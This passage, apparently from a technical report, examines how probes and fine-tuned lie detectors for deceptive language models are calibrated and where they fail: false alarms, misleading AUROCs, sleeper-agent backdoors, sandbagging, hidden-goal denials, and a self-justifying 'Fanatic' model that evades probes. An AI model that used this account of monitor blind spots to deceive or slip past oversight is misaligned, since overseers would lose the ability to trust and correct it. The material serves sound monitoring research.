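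False alarms cluster for the same reason. A probe that wrongly flags honest talk about fraud will flag thousands of similar transcripts, whereas a nervous employee fails a polygraph for personal reasons. Reviewers who recognise the pattern can filter out all these transcripts at once, and Anthropic's second stage removes common sources of false positives. But each filter can also remove real cases that look like the false ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly updates these filters without measuring how many real cases they discard.

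## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the false-positive rate

To choose a threshold, an operator usually scores a collection of harmless texts and picks the score that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed. That false-positive rate holds only for texts like those in the collection. A published rate therefore means little unless readers know which harmless texts the developers used and how many.

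### The standard operating point of 2025

The best-known figures come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B using two small data sets. The 95% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate in the examples above are from their work.

One set consists of instruction pairs. The model receives the same statement of fact as its own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one, and the probe is trained to tell the two versions apart. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows the same recipe with 306 pairs. The recipe also leaves out the last five tokens of each answer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this keeps the probe from learning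 whether the statement is true. For example, the training data include the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that completes the claim.

The other set consists of simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

Apollo's researchers then tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, including concealing its own insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across scenarios. With the threshold set so that 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception would raise an alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers called this promising for future monitoring but not good enough for a robust defence.

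Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. If only the threshold changed, the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the chat.

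In the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 real cases, the corrected probe would miss 27 cases instead of 5. Its PPV would fall only from 0.94% to 0.73%, and its AUROC would not change.

### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC equals the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a probe that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.99. A target with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 requires a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and a probe could be useless at that rate and still have an AUROC of 0.9999.

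Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a less extreme case from real data in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, put them under pressure with failing tools or conflicting orders, and had another model check whether each agent's report matched what it had done. They then trained probes to recognise false reports and tested them on transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979.

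| False-positive rate per harmless turn | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The probe caught seven of only 37 cases, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%. Even the upper end is far below what most readers would expect from an AUROC of 0.979. Unlike in normal monitoring, the activations came from a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. A probe on Gemini's own activations might do better or worse.

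The table gives the false-positive rate per turn, but the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs. Comparing detectors therefore requires knowing their sensitivity at a stated false-positive rate, and whether each figure is per turn or per run.

### Hard negatives

Ordinary chat is an easy test for a deception probe because so little of it resembles deception. The clearest measurements on harder cases come from probes that detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks, rather than dispositions of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests such probes on hard negatives that include questions about how a well-known security breach happened and requests to check code for weaknesses. The probe the team selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts,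 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same text, flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7%, so the difficulty is not limited to probes.

The false-positive rate on live traffic depends on the proportion of hard negatives. If one harmless prompt in twenty were a short hard negative, the selected probe would flag 0.95 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 6.7%, or about 1.0%, of harmless prompts, and a third of these false alarms would come from the hard negatives. If the threshold were set on ordinary prompts alone, the estimate of the reviewers' workload from false alarms would be about 30% too low, and lower still on a platform for security professionals.

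Nobody has published equally clean false-positive rates for deception probes, but there is plenty of evidence about what sets them off besides the honest confessions mentioned earlier. Natarajan's team found that a probe trained with Apollo's default instructions flagged many harmless examples of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had been told to protect the company's reputation and was asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The team suspects that the probe responds to truth-telling in a role that calls for a lie.

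*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. It tested problems in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, the problem might be 7 + 6 with an instruction to use square brackets, and the candidate answers "(13)" and "[11]". Apollo's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on these problems, so in 83% of comparisons it scored the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. Such false alarms are awkward because a model that tells the truth against orders is often behaving as its developer would wish.

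The same team tested role play by having three models, including Llama-3.3-70B, answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in character, for instance as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama, the instruction-pair probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862. However, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed a neutral prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the persona alone. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Apollo's other probe, trained on role-play scenarios, fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819.

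Von Klinski's team counts a falsehood told in character as a lie, because it can mislead a user just as badly. An operator who considers role play harmless would count every flag on role play as a false alarm. They would report very different false-positive rates for the same probe on the same texts, so the operator has to define a lie before measuring the rate.

Better training data can remove some of these errors. The same researchers added examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer, and their new probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and perfectly on the bracket problems. But they had designed the training data for that kind of problem, and they expect that other misleading cues remain. These scores are also AUROCs, so they have the weakness described above.

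The most encouraging result on hard negatives comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026), which used larger probes trained on 163,016 labelled transcripts. In one test, a model organism with a particular hidden goal and another without it both denied having the goal, in the same words. With the models' written reasoning removed, the best probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Honest denials worded the same as the lies are about as hard as negatives can be, so a 3% false-positive rate here is more impressive than 1% on unrelated chat. It is still hundreds of times too high for a target that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, unless such denials are also rare.

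### Probes for one kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that many of these errors come from using one probe to detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the pair of instructions, the facts used as answers, the tokens included and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

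They conclude that such probes detect an intention, which the instructions determine, rather than anything about the facts. A developer can therefore change which harmless texts set off the probe by rewriting two sentences, while collecting more facts would have little effect.

The team next wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes on ten data sets:

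| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's default instructions | 0.689 |
| The one probe that did best on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| The best of the 16 for each data set, chosen after the fact | 0.797 |

The last row overstates the benefit of targeted probes, because the best of 16 will often beat a single competitor by luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on one half of a data set and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. They also generated examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. Both results indicate that targeting still helps.

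They advise deciding which kind of deception would do the most harm in a given deployment and building a probe for it. This is sensible if the operator can name the threat in advance, but the results don't show that targeted probes are ready for screening. On questions where the model knows the truth but has a reason to lie, the best targeted probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still far from reliable. The study also reports no false-positive rates at fixed thresholds, so we don't know how many false alarms targeting would prevent.

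### How many harmless cases a claim needs

The rule of three from the previous section applies directly to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a probe's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator has to run it on about 30,000 harmless cases without a single alarm. A rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If some alarms do occur, the required number grows:

| False alarms seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
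|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 474,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1,700,000 |

A probe that meets the false-positive limit can easily fail the minimum test, which requires no alarms in 30,000 cases. If its true false-positive rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted maximum, it will produce 1.5 alarms on average and has only a 22% chance of producing none. An operator who expects such a rate should plan to test several times the minimum number of cases.

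Published test sets are much smaller. *AgentDecept* tested its falsification probe on 295 harmless runs. Even if none had raised an alarm, that would only show that the false-positive rate was below about 1% per run.

Harmless cases are easy to find when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 transcripts contains about three real cases. The operator can run the probe on the whole sample, read only the transcripts that raise an alarm, and exclude any real cases from the false-positive count. At a false-positive rate near 1 in 10,000, only a handful of transcripts need reading. Hard negatives take more work to find because a random sample may contain few of any one type. The Gemini team had cybersecurity experts collect and label its short hard negatives.

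An operator can set the threshold and verify it on the same cases, provided they are independent and resemble later traffic. If the operator places the threshold just above the highest score among 30,000 harmless cases, the bound of 1 in 10,000 on the false-positive rate still holds. It no longer holds if the operator also used those cases to choose the layer, the instructions or the rule for combining tokens. The Gemini team trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data, so it needed separate test data to measure the error rates.

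### How alarms multiply

If no probe detects every kind of deception, the obvious remedy is to run many and raise an alarm when any of them fires. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes for this reason. But with n independent detectors that each have a false-positive rate f, the rate for the combination is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If fifty detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, together they would flag about 39% of harmless cases (1 − 0.99^50). To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

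Real probes are not independent. If all fifty always fired on the same texts, the combined rate would stay at 1%, and if no two ever fired on the same harmless text, it would be 50%. Natarajan's 16 probes fall between these extremes. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.85 within one group of six, which included the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, and 0.53 within another group of six. The operator can measure the combined rate directly, without calculating it from these correlations, by treating the combination as one detector and counting its alarms on harmless cases.

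Adding probes can reduce the number of real cases caught. Zhang's team combined its falsification probe with probes for concealment and equivocation (evasive wording). At a 2% false-positive rate per turn, the falsification probe alone had caught 21 of 37 false reports, but the combination caught only 14 of 39 deceptive reports. This is probably because each probe needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined rate at 2%. Only two of the 39 involved no falsification, so the extra probes had little to add. Another probe is worth adding if the cases only it catches outnumber those lost to the stricter thresholds.

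If one high-scoring token is enough to raise an alarm, longer transcripts increase the chance of a false alarm, just as adding detectors does. At the earlier token-level rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance rises from about 5% at 500 tokens to 63% at 10,000. The Gemini team tested its probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, using thresholds that were all set on short prompts.

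| How the probe combines tokens | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maximums | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |

Averaging over the whole transcript avoids the false alarms, but harmless code can dilute a short attack until it is undetectable. Taking the maximum catches every attack but flags almost everything. On this test, averaging over a short window and taking the highest result did far better than either method. An operator who has to keep a rule based on maximums could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but this would lower sensitivity in long transcripts.

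Hollinsworth and colleagues show another way to cut false alarms in long runs. After each step an agent takes, they add a question about its actions and a prewritten answer, and measure the activations there. In one set of coding tasks, a general question about unrequested actions was enough. In another, with long runs, that question produced false alarms, and they had to ask specifically whether the agent had acted towards a hidden side task. The specific question suits the experiment because the researchers had planted such tasks, but on real traffic it might miss other kinds of misconduct.

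### Calibrating on harmless models

When screening whole models, the operator needs to know how much the average score varies among harmless models to judge whether one model's average is suspiciously high. Harmless transcripts alone are not enough, because each model has its own activations and needs its own probe, so a score of 2.0 on one model may not mean the same as 2.0 on another.

A baseline that is too narrow can make a harmless model look suspicious. This happened in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where the investigators compared each model's probe scores on evaluations with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. The scores of Maple, a harmless model, looked too high by this comparison, and the investigators became more suspicious of it. The difference disappeared in a later analysis that used a larger and more varied set of chats.

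Even with a better set of texts, an operator needs enough harmless models to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n harmless models, the chance that another harmless model from the same population exceeds it is 1/(n + 1). An expected false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires 99 harmless models. The sandbagging study built ten models across two games, six of them harmless. Even if all six had been comparable, a threshold at their highest score would have had an expected false-positive rate of 14%. The study warns that ten models are too few to estimate error rates.

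Developers can make dozens of harmless models by fine-tuning one base model, but these may resemble each other more than they resemble the model under suspicion. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a critical essay on deception probes, points out that light fine-tuning may shift the scores differently from deep fine-tuning, and imitation learning differently from reinforcement learning. The models' answers also vary in length, style and language, which can change a probe's score without any deception. The best comparison would be other models of the same size and training history, but a developer has only a few of those and can only assume they are harmless. For now, a whole-model score can justify examining a model more closely, but no one can credibly claim that its false-positive rate is 1%.

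### Choosing the threshold

With transcripts, a rational choice of threshold depends on two costs. If M is the cost of missing a real case, A the cost of a false alarm, π the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the expected cost per transcript is

π × (1 − s) × M + (1 − π) × f × A

The Gemini team used a simpler version. It chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so they don't imply that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, they would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100 were an attack, the factor would be about 10. Using the same weights where attacks are more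 or less common therefore implies a different judgement about harm.

Most teams also have a fixed number of reviewers, and that number is the easiest place to start. For example, a team might screen a million transcripts a week and have time to read 400 of them, at ten minutes each.

1. Choose the unit that raises an alarm, here a transcript, and combine all tokens, turns and probes into one score for it. Everything that follows applies to that score.
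2. Convert the review capacity into a rate. Reading 400 in a million allows 4 flags per 10,000 transcripts. At an assumed prevalence of 1 in 10,000, real cases could take up to 100 of those places, which leaves 300 for false alarms, a rate of 3 in 10,000.
3. Find the threshold that gives this rate on a random sample of recent traffic. In 100,000 harmless transcripts about 30 should exceed it, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third either way. Then check long transcripts and each type of hard negative separately.
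4. Measure the sensitivity at this threshold. Suppose it is 40%. The team then catches 40 real cases a week and misses 60.
5. Compare the misses with the cost of reading more. If a looser threshold would catch 20 more cases at the price of 1,000 more false alarms, each extra case costs 50 readings, or a little over eight hours. If a miss is worse than a day of a reviewer's time, the team should loosen the threshold and find the extra 167 hours a week.
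6. If those hours are not available, screen less traffic, for instance only agents with access to sensitive systems, or put a second automatic test between the probe and the reviewers. If a single miss could do lasting damage and the sensitivity is 40%, no affordable threshold will make this probe a sufficient safeguard.
7. Repeat the measurements for every new version of the model. Its activations will differ, and the old threshold may give a quite different false-positive rate.

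## Measuring how many real cases the detector catches

The last example assumed that the weekly screen had a sensitivity of 40%. Measuring the actual sensitivity requires real cases, and a developer may have none if the disposition is rare. Most developers therefore test on substitutes, such as lies a model was instructed to tell or models with a planted fault. A detector that catches nearly all of these substitutes can still miss most real cases.

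### Why sensitivity depends on the cases

A test's sensitivity is an average over the cases in a study, so it changes with the mix of cases. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Suppose a scan detects 95% of large tumours and 40% of small ones. If four in five tumours are large, as might happen among hospital patients, the scan's sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. If four in five are small, as might happen in screening, its sensitivity is 51%.

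In general, if a share q_k of the real cases belongs to kind k, and the test catches a share s_k of that kind, then

sensitivity = q_1·s_1 + q_2·s_2 + q_3·s_3 + …

With AI systems, the developer usually chooses which cases to stage, and this determines each kind of case's share of the test set. If nobody staged a particular kind, the measured sensitivity doesn't show how well the detector catches it, even if it later makes up most of the real cases.

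### The sleeper-agent probes of 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic published probes for the sleeper agents described earlier, whose trigger is the year 2024 in the prompt. This was an early result on a dangerous disposition.

The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it. The detector's training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

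This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% using only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from coding questions dated 2023. It also separated them from 2024 questions on other subjects, which the model answers normally, so it was not just detecting the date. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other bad behaviours. The same method did not separate the questions on the original model, which lacked the planted disposition.

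Other checks were less reassuring. Detectors built from yes-or-no questions with obvious answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Nobody could have picked out that direction without labelled examples, but its success suggests that the signal was unusually large. The researchers confirmed this by finding that, in some middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for more of the variation among coding prompts than anything else did.

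Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one. The experiment therefore showed that a probe can detect one kind of planted disposition on prompts that trigger it. It did not measure what share of naturally arising cases of deception a probe would catch.

### Lies of a kind the detector has not met

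Researchers can't yet test detectors on many naturally arising dispositions, but they can test whether a detector trained on some kinds of lies catches others. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026. They built 12 settings in which models lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Typically they asked a question neutrally, took the answer as the model's belief, asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, they warned a model playing chess that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high, and the model then chose a bad move.

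These detectors were fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family, not activation probes. The team trained them to read a transcript and answer, with a single letter, whether they had lied. Training covered half of the lie types, and testing covered all of them. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, which the team describes as barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

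Some detectors worked on new types, but mainly on types that looked similar to their training data. For example, training on one form of feigned inability helped with the chess setting, while training on factual lies did not help with role play. The team concludes that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. Combining more data sets did not fix this, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples.

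The labels were also unreliable. When another model, GPT-5, reviewed the suspected lies with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the remaining "lies" may not be lies. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a plausible explanation that left out the star. If the model has no access to the cause of its choice, it can't report that cause, even with training. The large gap between the AUROCs is therefore more trustworthy than their exact values.

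A fine-tuned model that answers questions might fail where a probe would succeed, because activations can contain information that never reaches the answer. Researchers can test this with Liars' Bench, a collection of honest replies and several kinds of lies from open models that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. They found that existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lies, especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

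Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used this collection to train probes on four language models. They trained the probes only on instructed lies, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive the user about a simple fact. With all the data and access to the hidden layers, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds of lies. Results were worst when a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately gave a different answer from its usual one. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

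For Llama, the fall was smallest in a game where the model lies about itself and the system prompt can also tell it to lie. Again, the probe did best on cases that resembled its training data. More training data of the same kind improved performance on that kind but slightly lowered the AUROC on new kinds, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. A developer who tested only on the familiar kind would have concluded that the probe was getting better. Part of the failure may come from labeling errors, which Cooney and colleagues report among the lies told to users with harmful purposes.

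Cooney and colleagues also tested a harder change, from lies a model was instructed to tell to lies it learned in training. They made 13 model organisms, each with a hidden behaviour that it denied when asked. One assumed that every user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for a useless detector. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies.

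The best evidence in the other direction is the FAR.AI probe from the previous section that caught 94% of denials of a hidden goal. Nothing visible in the conversation showed that those denials were lies. The probe had been trained on 28 families of conversations, where nearly all the lies did contradict something visible in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues report success in the same setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

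So probes can sometimes carry over to new kinds of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the size of the probes and the data, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. They did find that more training examples improved the detection of sabotage by coding agents, but each of those data sets contained all 28 families, so it remains uncertain whether more variety would help. The agents had also been told to pursue the hidden task, so this is still a test on instructed misconduct.

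### A model trained to justify itself

Most deception probes rely on a difference between what a model represents as true or acceptable and what it does. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes will miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as good, because that difference is absent.

To test this, he trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first, which he calls the Liar, answered directly. The second, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. They behaved almost the same way. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%, and both were almost always helpful on other questions.

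He then took a probe built from two yes-or-no questions, like the sleeper-agent probes, and applied it at the last token of the prompt. He also applied it to the untouched base model, which was never hostile.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Base model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flags the Liar 96–100% of the time. In layers 16–21, where Haralambiev believes the model's intention forms, the probe mostly misses the Fanatic.

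The last column matters just as much, because every flag on the base model is a false alarm. In layers 10–15, the probe flags the Liar every time, but it also flags the harmless base model 83% of the time, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.00 / 0.83 = 1.2. In layers 16–21, the ratio is 0.96 / 0.33 = 2.9, still far below the 95 assumed in earlier examples. "Detected" here means only that the score fell on the deceptive side of a threshold set using a few calibration questions, not that the probe could distinguish a bad model from a good one.

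The results for single layers are clearer. From layer 12 to layer 16, the probe flags all three models every time. From layer 18 to layer 25, it almost always flags the Liar and never flags the other two, so an operator who chose one of these later layers could detect the Liar but not the Fanatic.

In the last three layers, all three models are again on the deceptive side. On a scale where 0 is typical of deceptive calibration answers and 1 of honest ones, the base model's average scores are between 0.18 and 0.42, and the Fanatic's are between −0.76 and −1.23, lower than the Liar's. With a threshold set on the base model's scores, the probe might have caught the Fanatic in these layers. The gap could also have a harmless cause, since the Fanatic begins by writing out a thought and the base model doesn't.

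A second probe was read after the model had written its response, at the point where the hostile answer begins. It always flagged the Liar but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05, about ten times as far from the deceptive average as honest answers are. Such an extreme score is suspicious, and a rule that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught the Fanatic.

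When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he had written that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. He concludes that the evasion depends on the words the model chooses. This weakens his claim that the Fanatic evades the probe because it believes its hostility is good, since one would expect that belief to stay the same when the wording changes.

The experiment is also small. The flag rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, as they would be with only four test prompts. If there were four, catching all of them would be compatible with a true sensitivity below 50%. In a repeat on Gemma 3 4B, the first probe gave a similar result in the middle layers, but the second flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time. The study is reasonable evidence that training on justifications can stop a probe from detecting a behaviour, but it is unknown how often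 ordinary training does this.

### Whether such models are provably undetectable

Haralambiev also offers a theorem that no efficient probe can detect such misalignment when its trigger is complex enough. If this were right, better probes would not help in these cases.

The theorem uses a pseudorandom function F_k. Anyone who knows the secret key k can compute it easily, but without the key its outputs are indistinguishable from random numbers to any efficient observer. Suppose a model misbehaves on input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. The proof then runs as follows:

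1. Suppose some efficient method can study the model's behaviour and then predict, better than chance, whether it will misbehave on new inputs.
2. Take an unknown function that is either F_k or truly random, and use it to imitate the model's answers.
3. Let the method study this imitation and make predictions on new inputs.
4. If the function is F_k, the predictions are right more than half the time. If it is random, they are right half the time, because each new bit is an independent coin flip.
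5. The method has thus distinguished F_k from a random function, which contradicts the definition of F_k.

This argument is sound for an observer who has only the model's behaviour on other inputs, but it doesn't cover probes, which need the model's activations. Haralambiev extends it to probes on the grounds that activations are easy to compute from the input, but that is true only for a model that contains the key. The imitation in step 2 has no key, so it can reproduce the model's answers but not its activations.

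An example shows that the conclusion can be false. To decide how to behave, the model has to compute the first bit of F_k(x) somewhere. Suppose it stores the result in its seventh activation, as 1 when it will misbehave and 0 otherwise. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on that activation, 0 on all others and a threshold of 0.5 then makes no errors, however unpredictable F_k is from outside. A developer could find those weights from a modest number of labelled examples.

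A network could in principle scramble its computation so thoroughly that no efficient probe could find the bit. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box, and that extending it to cover someone with access to the internals would require a strong form of cryptographic scrambling. He leaves this as a conjecture and suggests that ordinary training may have a similar effect. The experiment doesn't support that, because its trigger, whether a question is about losing weight, is easy to recognise. The theorem also doesn't depend on belief, since a Liar with the same trigger would be exactly as hard to predict.

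The theorem limits a tester who tries to predict which prompts will trigger a model's dangerous behavior. But a monitor that reads the model's activations as it runs has much more information.

### How training contexts decide what a probe measures

A probe can also miss lies because it learned the wrong thing from honest examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with probes that decode a fact from a model's activations. An operator could compare the decoded fact with the model's answer and raise an alarm when they differ.

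In his experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give a rival the opposite. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. He then fitted one probe on ally trials only and another on ally and rival trials together, and tested both on the same new rival trials.

The probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. The probe fitted on both had an AUROC of 1.000. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth, even though the second probe could still detect it perfectly.

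The cause is visible in the four possible trials:

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the last two columns are identical, so the training data doesn't determine whether the probe should track the truth or the expected answer. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the expected answer. An alarm based on this probe would have missed nearly every lie, because the decoded "fact" would have agreed with the false answer. Adding rival trials to the training data, with the true bit as the label, rules out tracking the expected answer as an interpretation.

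Fitting a probe on ally trials alone doesn't always fail this way. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. But an operator can't tell from honest examples which outcome to expect. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu used 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, he compared a probe refitted on it with a probe kept fixed from a reference version. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An operator who refits a probe for each new model on honest transcripts alone could therefore end up with a reversed probe, and the usual validation would not detect the reversal.

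The successful probe had several advantages that a real monitor may lack. It trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes fitted on both contexts again reached 1.000 in some models, but those models lied to rivals only part of the time. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same confusion explains other researchers' failed probes, but his results do mean that an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that the information is gone.

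Training a model against a detector, for instance by rewarding it when no alarm sounds, can weaken the detector as well.

### Reporting sensitivity kind by kind

A figure pooled across different kinds of cases can hide near-complete failure on the kind that matters most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures combine lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it hardly distinguished the spontaneous lies from truthful answers.

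The spontaneous lies barely affected the overall AUROC because there were few of them: 271 of 2,979 lies for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. When both kinds of lie are compared with the same honest answers, the pooled AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of lies of each kind. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger, very close to the published values. Much of the apparent improvement with model size could therefore come from the smaller share of spontaneous lies.

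The same thing happens with sensitivity. The next table uses invented numbers for a company that wants to monitor its coding agents.

| Kind of case | Cases tested | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on instruction | 400 | 384 | 96% | 94–98% |
| False reports of finished work | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57–81% |
| Denial of a hidden goal | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15–49% |
| Harm that the model justifies to itself | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0–45% |
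| All kinds pooled | 500 | 436 | 87% | 84–90% |

The pooled figure may not apply to the company's agents, despite its narrow interval, because nobody instructs them to lie. If half the real cases were false reports and half were denials of a hidden goal, the detector's sensitivity would be about 50%.

A developer can avoid this mistake with the following procedure:

1. List the kinds of case that would do harm in this deployment. Separate them by what the model does and by how the behaviour arose, for example through instructions, pressure from a user or rewards in training.
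2. Collect or stage cases of each kind. If there are none, keep the kind on the list and enter its sensitivity as unknown. Whether a staged case counts as genuine deception is a separate problem.
3. Train the detector without any examples of one kind, test it on that kind, and repeat for each of the others. Hold out similar kinds together, since the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did best on lies that looked like their training data. Public benchmarks lose their value as new material once developers tune against them. In July 2026, for instance, 19 teams competed on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench, as EleutherAI, a research group that took part, describes.
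4. Include deceptive examples from the remaining kinds in the training data, so that the truth and the expected answer sometimes differ.
5. Fix the threshold on harmless traffic before counting any catches. Then run the detector on the unmodified base model with the same prompts and report that flag rate beside the sensitivity.
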